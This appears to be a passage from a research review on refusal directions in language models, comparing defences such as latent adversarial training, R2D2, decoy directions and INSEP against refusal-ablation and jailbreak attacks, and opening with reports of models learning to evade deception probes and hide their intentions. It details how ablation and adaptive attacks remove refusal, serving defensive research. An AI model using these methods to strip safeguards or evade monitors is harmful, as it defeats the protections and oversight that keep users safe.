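These tests are easier than real monitoring. For harmfulness, the new probes learned from labelled BeaverTails answers, so a high AUC means that the model still represents harmful text written by others differently from benign text. A probe might still miss the model's own misbehaviour if the model had learned to disguise it. An auditor also needs labelled examples to fit a new probe, and these are hard to get for deception that nobody has noticed. Honesty probes transferred poorly to new situations even before the adversarial training. On MASK, a probe fitted to Liars' Bench reached an AUC of only 0.73 on the original Qwen model, and 0.72 or 0.69 after training.

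Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Mowshowitz about straightforward training of language models on interpretability signals, but thinks a different design could avoid the most direct failure. In that design, one part of the system holds beliefs and another holds desires, and the two learn separately. A detector reads the beliefs, but its reward changes only the desires, so no gradient trains the beliefs to evade it. In a later correction, Byrnes added that this protection is incomplete, because reward will reinforce any deceptive plan that the system happens on and the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave's results with GRPO fit that concern, since their models learned to evade a detector whose activations they could not alter.

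No one yet knows how long a model can train against a probe before it starts to hide. The harmfulness runs lasted at most 50 steps of 16 answers each, or 800 answers, and the honesty runs lasted at most 30 steps. That is far less training than in the reinforcement-learning runs where OpenAI's models also improved at first but then learned to conceal their intentions.

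## What happens to the refusal direction under other kinds of training

ReFAT and DeepRefusal train a model to refuse without its refusal direction, so a change in that direction is unsurprising. To know how much of the change comes from targeting the direction, we need a comparison with training that doesn't target it. Researchers have measured the direction after two such methods, latent adversarial training and R2D2, whose adversaries search for anything that makes the model comply.

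### Llama 2 after latent adversarial training

Abbas and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 2 7B. One was Meta's released chat model, with its ordinary safety training. They trained the other two further, one against perturbations of the token embeddings and the other against perturbations of the residual stream at layer 4 (latent adversarial training, or LAT). For each version, they computed a refusal vector as the difference in mean activations between 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions at layer 14 of 32. They then attacked each model by ablating its own vector at every layer and token, and repeated the attack with the vectors from the chat model and the LAT model.

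The table shows the percentage of 520 harmful requests that each model still refused, so higher is safer.

| Model under attack | Its own vector | Vector from the chat model | Vector from the LAT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released chat model | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| With embedding-space training | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| With LAT | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT made the model more vulnerable to its own vector, because the LAT model refuses least in the first column. But both the model and the attack vary in that column. In the other two columns, where the vector is fixed, the LAT model refuses most often. The LAT model's vector is a stronger attack, lowering refusal more than the alternatives in all three models. LAT therefore made the model somewhat better at withstanding any given vector, but also gave attackers a more effective one.

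The statistics support this reading. The gap between 16.9% and 20.4% in the first column is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be noise. The LAT model's lead over the chat model is about 2.1 standard errors with the chat model's vector and 2.9 with the LAT vector.

Testing a model only with a refusal vector freshly extracted from it can overstate its robustness. The embedding-trained model refuses 38.1% of requests when attacked with its own vector, but only 24.0% with a vector from the ordinary chat model and 13.7% with the LAT vector. The 38.1% looks like the best result in the table mostly because the model's own vector is poor, not because its refusal mechanism is robust. An adaptive attacker should therefore try directions from related models as well as one from the target.

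### Concentrated or distributed?

To see how LAT had changed the representation, Abbas and colleagues subtracted a harmless activation from each harmful one and applied singular value decomposition to the differences. This splits the differences into perpendicular components, ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for.

| Model | First component | Second component | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
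| Released chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| With embedding-space training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
| With LAT | 54% | 20% | 74% |

They call the LAT representation more concentrated and easier to approximate with a single vector. Earlier in the paper, however, they note that harmful and harmless activations overlap more after LAT, and suggest that the encoding is more complex and can't easily be captured by one direction.

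The results partly support both descriptions. The variation is more concentrated in the LAT model, where the first two components explain much more of it than in the chat model. But most of the increase is in the second component. The first component is ten times as large as the second in the chat model and less than three times as large in the LAT model. The difference between harmful and harmless requests now lies mainly along two directions instead of one, with less of it spread across many smaller ones.

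The second component might carry part of the refusal signal, but it could also reflect the prompts' topics or a side effect of the training perturbations. Ablating it alone and then together with the first component would help distinguish these explanations, but Abbas and colleagues removed only single vectors. They found that layer 14 remained the most effective layer to attack in all three models, so LAT had not moved refusal to other layers.

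Results vary widely in later tests of how well LAT resists ablation. Yu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues got very different attack success rates on Llama 3 8B, and *Decoy Direction Optimization* reports a much lower rate, 6.8%. The model in that last test answered only 20.8% of harmless XSTest questions, and the automated refusal-removal tool Heretic still succeeded against it 82.3% of the time.

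Brugere and colleagues applied LAT to eight models and found an average harm score of 0.436 under plain ablation of the refusal direction, barely below the 0.455 of undefended models. When the attack also added an offset after deleting the direction, the score was 0.043, compared with 0.462 without a defence. LAT's resistance evidently depends a great deal on how the attacker removes the direction.

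### R2D2 and the difference between replayed and fresh attacks

R2D2 searches for actual prompts instead of perturbing activations. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, used it to train Mistral 7B for 500 steps. They kept a pool of 180 adversarial prompts. At each training step, GCG improved eight of them with five search steps each, and every 50 steps the procedure reset a fifth of the pool. The loss had three parts:

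L = L(ordinary conversation) + 0.5 · L(away from the harmful answer) + 0.5 · L(towards a refusal)

Nothing in this loss refers to the refusal direction. For comparison, Lan and colleagues trained the same base model on ordinary conversations alone.

In the replayed test, they generated GCG prompts once from a fixed source model and used them on every checkpoint. For three R2D2 checkpoints, they also ran GCG and AutoDAN from scratch on 400 harmful requests. All figures are percentages. A dash marks a test they did not run.

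| Training step | Replayed GCG | Fresh GCG | Fresh AutoDAN | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Comparison model, replayed GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 50.5 |
| 100 | 0.0 | – | – | 100.0 | 57.0 |
| 250 | 3.5 | 41.5 | 15.8 | 66.4 | 58.8 |
| 500 | 25.0 | 61.3 | 27.0 | 22.8 | 57.8 |

The zeros at steps 50 and 100 don't show robustness, because the model refused every safe XSTest prompt too. At step 50, it also refused all 60 prompts in a separate test of everyday requests. By step 500, annotators rated 87% of its answers to those requests at least partly helpful, compared with 100% for the comparison model.

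At step 250, the model looks nearly secure on the replayed test, but fresh GCG succeeds about twelve times as often. The gap is especially notable because R2D2 trains against GCG. Training uses short searches on a small pool, so the model probably learns to resist the prompts those searches find, while a full search finds others.

At step 500, fresh GCG attacks succeed more often against the R2D2 model than replayed ones do against the comparison model. Lan and colleagues did not run fresh attacks on the comparison model, so it is unclear how much protection R2D2 still gave at that point.

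### Where the refusal direction went

Lan and colleagues also followed the refusal direction through training. At each checkpoint, they computed differences in means for a range of layers and the last five token positions. Like Arditi and colleagues, they excluded the last layers and any direction whose ablation changed the model's output on safe prompts too much. They then chose the direction with the highest score. The score is higher if adding the direction makes the model's activations on safe prompts resemble those on refused prompts, and if removing it makes activations on harmful prompts resemble those on safe ones.

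Through step 100, the best direction was in layer 23 or 24. At steps 250 and 500, it was in layer 0, the first layer. Lan and colleagues conclude that R2D2 moved control of refusal from late layers to early ones.

To check whether refusal had also spread over more directions, they stacked the differences in means into a matrix and computed its effective rank. If qᵢ is component i's share of the total squared singular values, then

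effective rank = exp( −Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ )

The result is 1 if one component accounts for everything and 2 if two components have equal shares. Shares of 95% and 5% give 1.22. Lan and colleagues found values near 1.24 throughout training, with at least 95% of the total in a single component, so by this measure refusal did not spread across more components as its direction changed.

That conclusion needs some caution because of how they built the matrix. Each row is an average over all prompts for one layer and token position, so we can't tell from it whether the model refuses different kinds of request along different directions. They also didn't scale the rows to equal length, and the gap between harmful and harmless activations usually grows with depth. In Llama 3.2 1B, Brugere and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.72 in the early layers and 5.44 in the late ones. If Mistral is similar,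 the late layers mostly determine the effective rank, and a change in the early layers would barely affect it.

The direction in layer 0 may also not control refusal in the usual sense. The part of its score that measures whether adding it produces refusal-like activations was only about 0.20, compared with 0.97 for the earlier directions. Late-layer directions could still separate harmful requests from safe ones, but ablating them now changed the model's behavior on safe prompts too much for them to pass the test. The direction in layer 0 may therefore have been selected mainly because the stronger candidates no longer qualified.

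Ablating it also had the opposite of the expected effect. At step 500, removing the direction at its own layer reduced the success of replayed attacks from 25.0% to 0.3% and raised refusals of safe prompts from 22.8% to 36.4%. Removing the three main directions at that layer raised those refusals to 96.8%. Perhaps this part of layer 0 helps the model recognise ordinary requests, and without it the model refuses them as it learned to refuse strange-looking GCG prompts.

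A refusal direction that has moved to another layer or rotated is not evidence that a model has become more robust. The comparison model had no adversarial training and stayed easy to jailbreak, yet its best direction had moved to an early layer by step 50. Its leading directions also rotated by up to 53 degrees during training, compared with 43 for R2D2. Refusal also moved in Llama 2 under DeepRefusal, and an attacker could still find it. However, Lan and colleagues studied only one model with one random seed.

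### Refusals that begin in different ways

Refusal might also become harder to ablate without an adversary in training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traces the single refusal direction to the fact that most refusals in the training data begin with the same word.

The argument starts from the gradient. At the last layer, a language model scores each possible next token k by comparing the activation h with that token's output vector wₖ. If the training example is a refusal that begins with token r, the gradient of the loss with respect to h is

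g = −wᵣ + Σₖ pₖwₖ

where pₖ is the probability the model currently gives to token k. Gradient descent moves against g, so it pushes h towards wᵣ. If every refusal begins with "I", training pushes all harmful requests towards the same vector. If refusals begin in different ways, it pushes them in different directions.

Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which divides the sum of a matrix's squared singular values by the largest of them:

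stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank of the matrix that records the first token of each refusal is 1 divided by the fraction of refusals that start with the most common token. It equals 1 if all refusals start with "I", 2 if half of them do, and 16 if 16 different openings are equally common.

Unlike the effective rank, the stable rank depends only on the share of the largest component. Calculated from the percentages in Abbas and colleagues, it is about 2.0 for the ordinary Llama 2 chat model and 1.9 after LAT. It does not reflect the main change, which is the growth of the second component.

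Varied first tokens affect the gradient most directly at the last layer, while ablation works best with directions from the middle of the network. Labunets proves that if the same matrix carried the gradient backwards for every prompt, the gradients' stable rank could change by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the ratio of the matrix's largest to its smallest singular value. Real transformers don't meet that condition, because the matrix depends on the prompt. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the gradients still varied in the middle of the network, with a stable rank about 2.3 times as high at layer 7 as at layer 15.

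Other measurements on the same model support the idea that refusal training creates the direction. The base model had no direction whose removal noticeably reduced refusal, but there was one after supervised fine-tuning. When Labunets took single small training steps towards refusals, the layer 7 activations moved along the refusal direction. Steps towards compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way.

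In the main experiment, Labunets trained OLMo to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. To make the models comparable, Labunets tested each one at the first checkpoint where it refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the activations had a higher stable rank and ablating one direction lowered the refusal rate less. The largest drop during training was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16.

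The test was adaptive in that Labunets extracted a new direction from each trained model. The extraction used the same prompts as the damage measurement, which favours the attacker. But the attack removed only one direction. If varied openings work by spreading refusal over several directions, an attacker would probably try to remove several, and Labunets leaves that test for later work. Merchan and colleagues' results with ReFAT suggest that removing several directions matters, since their model withstood more deletions than the original but eventually stopped refusing.

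The benefit may also be smaller than the experiment suggests. OLMo had already learned to refuse harmful requests before it saw the chemistry questions. It could have reused its existing refusal direction for refusals in familiar words, but had to learn a new one for refusals with unfamiliar openings. A model that learned varied refusals from the start might still use one direction for all of them.

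A related defence, extended-refusal fine-tuning, spreads the refusal signal over more tokens of the answer. Young cites results showing that abliteration lowered the refusal rate of models trained this way by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% for ordinary models. According to Brugere and colleagues' survey, the defence's developers tested it against only one kind of removal attack.

### Corrupting the attacker's estimate

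Two defences from late 2026 do use the refusal direction, so they are not controls in the same sense. They try to stop an attacker from estimating the direction correctly, whereas ReFAT trains the model to refuse after losing it.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* edits a few little-used neurons in the MLPs of a finished model and leaves the other weights alone. Each edited neuron reads the activation's component a along the refusal direction and writes a decoy vector u, perpendicular to that direction. The size of the decoy is

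s · β · a² · sigmoid(βa)

where s and β are adjustable constants. Because a is squared, harmful requests produce much larger decoys. If harmful requests have a component of 2.5 and harmless ones 0.5, the decoy is at least 25 times as large for the harmful ones.

An attacker who computes a difference in means then finds mostly the decoy. If the original difference is 2 units along the refusal direction and the decoy adds 10 units along u, the combined difference has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the decoy and 0.20 with the refusal direction. Ablating the combined difference should therefore leave most of the refusal direction intact.

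This geometry can't be the whole explanation, because removing a difference in means always makes the harmful and harmless averages equal at the layer and token where the attacker measured it, with or without a decoy. The model must recover the distinction somewhere else, perhaps at tokens where the decoy and the refusal signal have different proportions. To train for this, the method simulates the attack and adjusts the decoys to minimize the attack's effect on the model's output. This adjustment is essential, because ablation still succeeded 72.3% of the time against random decoys.

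With optimised decoys, the success rate of ordinary ablation on Llama 3 8B fell from 85.1% to 1.8%, and Heretic's fell from 88.7% to 18.0%. The decoys did less against PAIR, whose success rate fell from 55.1% to 37.5%. The model still answered 91.6% of harmless XSTest questions, and the optimisation took about two minutes on one GPU.

The defence did much worse in the adaptive test, where the attacker re-estimated the direction on the defended model up to eight times. The attack's highest success rate was 65%, against a version with more varied decoys that was built to resist such attacks. It reached 58% against the best of the trained defences in the comparison and 60% against ReFAT. ReFAT's answers also deteriorated badly under this attack, which probably lowered the measured success rate.

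INSEP, from Brugere and colleagues, instead tries to remove the difference that the attacker measures. Let p be an activation's component along the current difference in means. At each layer, INSEP reduces

(mean harmful p − mean harmless p)² / (variance of harmful p + variance of harmless p)

If the means are 2 units apart and each variance is 0.5, this separability is 4. Moving the means to 0.2 units apart reduces it to 0.04. Dividing by the variances prevents the model from lowering the separability just by shrinking all its activations. At every training step, INSEP's adversary uses the known mechanism to select the harmful and harmless prompts that are currently easiest to tell apart, instead of perturbing activations. Other loss terms preserve the model's refusals and its helpful answers.

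On Llama 3.2 1B, training reduced the AUC along the refusal direction from 0.997 to 0.488, about chance. A better linear classifier could still separate harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.999, but an attacker who ablated the classifier's direction got a harm score of only 0.036, compared with 0.395 on the undefended model. The classifier probably detects what a request is about rather than whether the model will refuse it.

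Brugere and colleagues' benchmark can also be used to roughly compare defences that use the refusal direction with those that don't. The table gives harm scores averaged over the eight models. Booster is a defence against harmful fine-tuning, and ART, like ReFAT, trains the model to keep refusing when a direction is removed.

| Defence | Uses the refusal direction | Ablation | Heretic |
|---|---|---|---|
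| None | – | 0.455 | 0.820 |
| LAT | No | 0.436 | 0.506 |
| Booster | No | 0.353 | 0.645 |
| Circuit breakers | No | 0.281 | 0.571 |
| ReFAT | Yes | 0.643 | 0.704 |
| ART | Yes | 0.368 | 0.371 |
| INSEP | Yes | 0.080 | 0.081 |

INSEP does far better than the other methods, but methods designed around the refusal direction do not generally have an advantage. Circuit breakers, which were not designed around it, resist ablation better than ReFAT or ART. Some of the low scores come from damaged models. On Mistral 7B, only 62% of answers were coherent after training with circuit breakers. The competing methods' default settings may also explain part of INSEP's lead.

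The benchmark's attacker was only partly adaptive. On Llama 3.2 1B, an attacker who could choose among the last five token positions as well as the layers raised INSEP's worst harm score to 0.328. Training INSEP on all five positions lowered that score to 0.133. The undefended model scored 0.795. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who uses gradient descent on the defended model to optimise the direction, which was the harder test for DeepRefusal.

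INSEP offers no protection against an attacker who retrains the model. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the INSEP version of Llama 3.2 1B had a harm score of 0.717, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.727.

### Refusal removal across model generations

Young compared five older and newer releases from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families and found that refusal had not consistently become harder to remove as developers changed their training without a dedicated defence. Young tested Arbitrary-Rank Ablation as well as direction-based methods, and after Arbitrary-Rank Ablation the newer release kept from 26 percentage points less refusal than its predecessor to 34 points more.

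Most of these differences are uncertain because they rest on few runs. Only the increase in OLMo's resistance to direction-based removal clearly exceeded the variation between runs. The newer Gemma release's apparent gain in resistance came entirely from a set of requests for malicious code. On the public test sets, its refusals were easier to remove than the older release's.

Young gave every method the same limited search budget, so the results are weak evidence about how a more persistent attacker would do. The study also did not measure how refusal is represented inside these models. A newer model might resist removal because its refusal is spread over more directions, but Young points out that the cause could also be a different architecture or later layers that partly compensate for the edit.

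Training a model to resist one kind of tampering doesn't necessarily protect it against another. Young cites tests on Llama 3.1 8B in which a simple refusal-removal attack succeeded 99% of the time on the undefended model and still succeeded 79% to 98% of the time on versions defended against harmful fine-tuning.

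## When refusal does not lie along one direction

A guided adversary is limited by how accurately it estimates the mechanism it attacks. ReFAT and DeepRefusal train against a direction whose removal is supposed to stop the model from refusing. But removing other directions may stop refusals just as well, and the chosen direction may mix several signals. That direction may also mean nothing in another model, even one with the same architecture and training data.

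### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Tom Wollschläger and colleagues optimise a random vector r by gradient descent on three losses. The first falls as the model answers harmful requests more often with r ablated, and the second falls as it refuses harmless requests more often with r added. The third penalises any change that the ablation makes to harmless answers. Ablating the resulting directions removed refusal about as well as ablating differences in means, and it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, by about 40% less.

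The group then searched for whole regions of such directions. They optimised N perpendicular vectors b₁ … b_N so that every combination with non-negative weights is itself a refusal direction:

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

Such a region is a cone. To test one, the group sampled 256 directions from it and ablated each separately. They found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. In higher-dimensional cones, more of the sampled directions had little effect, and this happened at lower dimensions in smaller models.

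A single refusal mechanism can produce a cone of refusal directions. Suppose harmful requests have a component of 2 along each of two perpendicular directions, r̂₁ and r̂₂, harmless requests have 0 along both, and the model refuses when the two components add up to more than 3. Ablating either direction leaves a sum of 2, so the model complies. Ablating the diagonal between them leaves 0, and ablating any other direction between them leaves a sum between 0 and 2. All of these are therefore refusal directions, even though the model decides whether to refuse from a single sum.

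### Orthogonal and independent directions

If r̂₁ and r̂₂ are orthogonal, ablating r̂₁ doesn't change the component along r̂₂ at that layer, but it can change that component at later layers. For example, if the MLP at layer 12 takes the component along r̂₁ as input and adds the same amount along r̂₂, ablating r̂₁ at layer 10 also removes what the MLP would have added along r̂₂. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this kind of interference when they optimised a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

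They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are independent if, at every layer l,

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, r₁) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ with r₂ ablated, r₁)

and the same holds with r₁ and r₂ exchanged. With a penalty for breaking this condition, they found several refusal directions that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of one another. Later directions in the search tended to be weaker, but all worked better than random vectors. On Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose with each independent direction they added to the ablation, and four together did better than the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers gave no such improvement. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026), in *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, also suppressed refusal more effectively by ablating several directions than by ablating one.

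Signals can be independent in this sense and still feed into one decision. In the example, r̂₁ and r̂₂ are independent because ablating one leaves the other at 2, but a single later step adds them up. The group also optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, which they list as a limitation. The experiments are good evidence that several signals contribute to refusal, but weaker evidence that the model has several separate ways of deciding to refuse.

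### Training against one direction out of two

Suppose a developer knows only r̂₁ and trains the model to refuse while r̂₁ is removed. The gradient along r̂₁ is zero, so training has to increase the component along r̂₂, say from 2 to 4. The table shows the sum of the components that remains under each attack, and the model refuses when that sum is above 3.

| Training | Components for harmful requests | No attack | r̂₁ ablated | r̂₂ ablated | Both ablated |
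|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| With r̂₁ ablated | (2, 4) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With r̂₁ or r̂₂ ablated in turn | (4, 4) | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The model in the second row passes the developer's test but fails when an attacker ablates r̂₂. A prompt that lowers the component along r̂₂ from 4 to 0.5 also makes it fail, since the sum falls to 2.5. The component along r̂₁ stays at 2, so a monitor on that direction would detect nothing. The third model withstands ablation of either direction alone, but a newly computed difference in means would point along the diagonal, and ablating that removes both components.

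Such an attack matters in practice only if prompts can affect the second direction. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this by adding a term to GCG that rewards suffixes for suppressing one of their independent directions. The suffixes greatly weakened that direction and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating it did. The suffixes were also optimised to produce a compliant opening, so suppressing the direction may not account for all of the 36%.

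### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A difference in means probably mixes a signal for harm with a signal for refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two signals using the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it accepted and harmless requests it refused. They computed one cluster of activations from harmful requests the model refused and another from harmless requests it accepted, then checked where the mistakes fell between the two clusters.

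At the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template, requests clustered by whether the model was about to refuse them, so harmful requests that it accepted fell in the same cluster as harmless ones. At the last token of the user's instruction, requests clustered by harmfulness. The researchers therefore took a refusal direction from the end of the template and a harmfulness direction from the instruction's last token.

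Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the group needed a test where the two would have opposite effects. They appended a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "No" or "Certainly". For a harmless request, the model normally answers "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

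The first result is strong evidence, because a direction that only produced refusal wording would have pushed the answer towards "No". The second result is weaker evidence, because the refusal direction may produce a "No" whatever the model's judgement. In a discussion of their online summary, Zhao and colleagues accepted that the refusal direction may elicit refusal words rather than a decision to decline.

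The harmfulness signal was also harder to disrupt than refusal. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed it, and some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. A detector based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 identified 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasion techniques, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate safety classifier. Harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did.

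A harmfulness direction measured at the instruction's last token can capture punctuation instead, though. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, extracted such a direction from models built on 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of the runs, the identity of the last token explained 97–99% of the variation along it. In their data, 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, so the direction mostly reflected how the sentence ended. Punctuation can't easily explain Zhao and colleagues' steering results, but an adversary built from data with this kind of imbalance could end up altering the model's representation of punctuation instead of harmfulness during training.

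The effect of guided training depends on which signal the adversary removes. If it removes only refusal, the model can still detect harm and can learn another way to refuse based on it. If it also removes harmfulness, the model has to learn to refuse requests that it represents as harmless, which may account for some of the over-refusal in the ReFAT and LATPC experiments. The mixture of the two signals depends on the layer as well as the token. In Llama 3.1 8B, *HARC* finds that the two directions diverge most in the late layers.

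*HARC* proposes fine-tuning the model to couple the two directions, both in the prompt and in the answer. Simply amplifying the harmfulness signal does not work as well. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tests this on Qwen2.5 1.5B under a prefilling attack. A monitor that read the harmfulness signal caught every harmful prompt with no false alarms. Adding the same signal back at the best settings restored refusal of harmful prompts to 71–83%, but the model then also refused 40–50% of harmless ones.

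### Different reasons for refusing

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as missing information or requests they cannot carry out. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, each from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless prompts. On Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular.

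Steering along any of the eleven directions had a similar effect on how often models refused, but the wording of the refusals depended on the direction. The direction for requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it isn't human, and the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. The similarity in refusal rates is less informative than it seems, because at the reported steering strengths most directions made the models refuse nearly every request, including harmless ones.

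Ablation separated the directions much better. The table shows the percentage of previously refused prompts that each model no longer refused.

| Ablated direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From general safety requests | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Most effective of the eleven | 73.5 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| From a mixture of all eleven sets | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

The mixed direction is still a single vector, so these results partly support the view that the paper's title disputes. One direction can remove most refusals if the prompts used to find it are varied enough. This is encouraging for guided training and supports the remedy that Yu and colleagues suggested after ReFAT's failures in Italian and slang. However, the first row is hard to reconcile with the paper's text, which reports that ablating the safety direction made refusals of safety-related requests collapse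 but left refusal rates of 30–50% on the other kinds.

Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to break the directions down into features. They found a small set of features that were active across the eleven kinds of refusal, and many that appeared in only one or a few. The shared features would explain why a mixed direction works so well.

### Features that become active after an ablation

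Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t*, used sparse autoencoders to look for the smallest sets of features whose removal makes a model comply. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they started with the features closest to the refusal direction and discarded those that hardly affected the probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal. This left 110 distinct features for Llama 3.1 8B and 2,538 for Gemma 2 2B. Ablating them made Llama comply with 70% of the prompts and Gemma with 33%, while ablating equal numbers of random active features made the models comply with almost none.

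Many of the critical features, 77 on Llama and 1,656 on Gemma, were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. When the group left these features out of the ablation, the number of jailbroken prompts fell from about 600 to 372 on Llama and from about 280 to 103 on Gemma, even though removing an inactive feature should have no effect. The group concluded that ablating the active features switches on dormant ones that preserve the refusal.

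Such backup routes to refusal could help or hinder training with a guided adversary. Training under ablation might strengthen an existing backup, which should be easier than building a new one. But a developer who lists the features active on ordinary harmful prompts would miss part of the mechanism.

The evidence for backups is weaker on Llama than the counts suggest. After the ablation, 74% of the dormant features became active on template tokens, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that begins every text. In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so under the same ablation the marker has the same activations whether or not the request is harmful. Activity there can't detect harm, although it may affect how the model responds at later tokens. When the group activated the dormant features at that position in Gemma, the model called meditation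 "potentially harmful" and, at higher strengths, refused to discuss it. Llama gave no clear refusals in the same test.

### Moving a direction or an attack to another model

A refusal direction found in one model can fail in another, even when the two models behave identically. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows why. Suppose the first model computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x and w reads out the answer. The second uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the readout Qᵀw, for some invertible matrix Q. The two matrices cancel, so both models give the same output for every input, and any attack on the input works equally well on both.

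An attack on the representation doesn't carry over in the same way. Adding δ changes the first model's output by w · δ but the second's by w · (Qδ). If Q is a random rotation and δ is the most damaging vector for the first model, the change in the second model's output is on average about √(2/(πH)) times as large, where H is the number of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions that is 1.2%, and half the time the output moves in the opposite direction. Adding Q⁻¹δ instead would restore the full effect, but the attacker would need to know Q.

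The group's experiments with language models fit this account. The researchers optimised soft prompts, which are sequences of 80 free vectors placed before the request instead of real words. These prompts rarely worked on independently developed models, whose representations of the same text had cosine similarities below 0.05. They transferred between 13 checkpoints fine-tuned from one Llama 3 model, whose representations had similarities above 0.9. The prompts' strength varied a lot between runs even on the model they were built for, which makes the failures to transfer somewhat less conclusive.

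To test refusal directions, Chang and colleagues took base models of 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 25 different datasets with three random seeds each, and gave each one the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. Their main experiment measured how often each of 150 models failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. These rates had an average correlation of 0.984 between models built on the same pretraining run, 0.811 between different runs on the same data, and 0.779 between runs on different data. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective against both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

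For the internal tests, they used twelve models, made by applying four versions of safety training to each of three pretraining runs on the same data. Ablating each model's own refusal direction raised the average non-refusal rate on plain harmful requests from 26% to 94%. They then ablated directions taken from other models and divided the resulting increase in non-refusal by the increase from the model's own direction, so a ratio of 1 means the other model's direction was an equally strong attack.

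| Ablated direction | Relative increase, mean of twelve models |
|---|---|
| From the same pretraining run, other safety training | 1.007 |
| From another pretraining run, unchanged | 0.003 |
| From another pretraining run, rotated | 0.903 |
| Rotated with a map fitted on mismatched prompts | 0.043 |

The rotation brings the two models' activations on the same text as close together as possible. It has the same role as Q⁻¹ in Gupta and colleagues' proof, and the first two rows match their results for related and unrelated models. But the rotated direction may not be the target's own refusal direction. In three models, rotated directions with a cosine of only about 0.5 to the closest candidate direction worked about as well as the model's own refusal direction. In three others, rotated directions with cosines above 0.9 achieved relative increases of only 0.59 to 0.79. One would expect the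 first finding if many directions can stop refusal, but the attack may also have been strong enough to reach its ceiling.

A developer who uses a direction to guide training should be able to reuse it across fine-tuned versions of the same base model, but has to extract it again or fit a rotation after a new pretraining run. The same applies to attackers, though fitting a rotation helps them little because anyone who can record the target's activations can compute a new difference in means. Jailbreak prompts transfer much better between pretraining runs. The 10% of prompts most effective against one of Chang and colleagues' models jailbroke models from other runs on the same data only about 7% less often.

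### When a partial map is enough

Knowing only some of the directions that could stop refusal may still be enough for defence, because a guided adversary only needs to cover those that practical attacks use. Yu and colleagues' reset experiment supports this, since restoring one component defeated most of four kinds of jailbreak. DeepRefusal's result on Llama 3 also supports it, since training against a single direction stopped attacks along cone-based directions too.

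Chang and colleagues provide an estimate of how much one direction accounts for. For each jailbreak prompt, they changed one model's component along its own refusal direction to match the standardised value in a model from another pretraining run. If z is a component measured in standard deviations from its model's mean, σ is the edited model's standard deviation and r̂ its refusal direction, the edit adds

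σ · (z_other − z_own) · r̂

at layer 13, from the last token of the prompt onwards. This made the edited model fail on more of the same prompts as the other model, covering 49% of the distance between the correlation for different runs and the correlation for the same run. Assigning the values to the wrong prompts made the two models less alike. One number per prompt therefore explained about half of the difference in which jailbreaks worked, which is a lot for a single direction but leaves the other half to something else. The experiment covered small models trained on one dataset, and concerns differences between models, not the total effect of a jailbreak.

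When the known directions don't capture all of refusal, the other option is to recompute the direction during training, so that the adversary can still target refusal after its direction changes. Coalson and Hong's repeated ablation is the best evidence for this approach, provided that training also keeps the earlier directions deleted. The weak results of the DeepRefusal variant with a recomputed direction are evidence against it. Finding a suitable direction each time can also be hard. In five of the twelve models, Chang and colleagues found no candidate that passed the usual tests, and had to drop the limit on how much ablation may change harmless answers.

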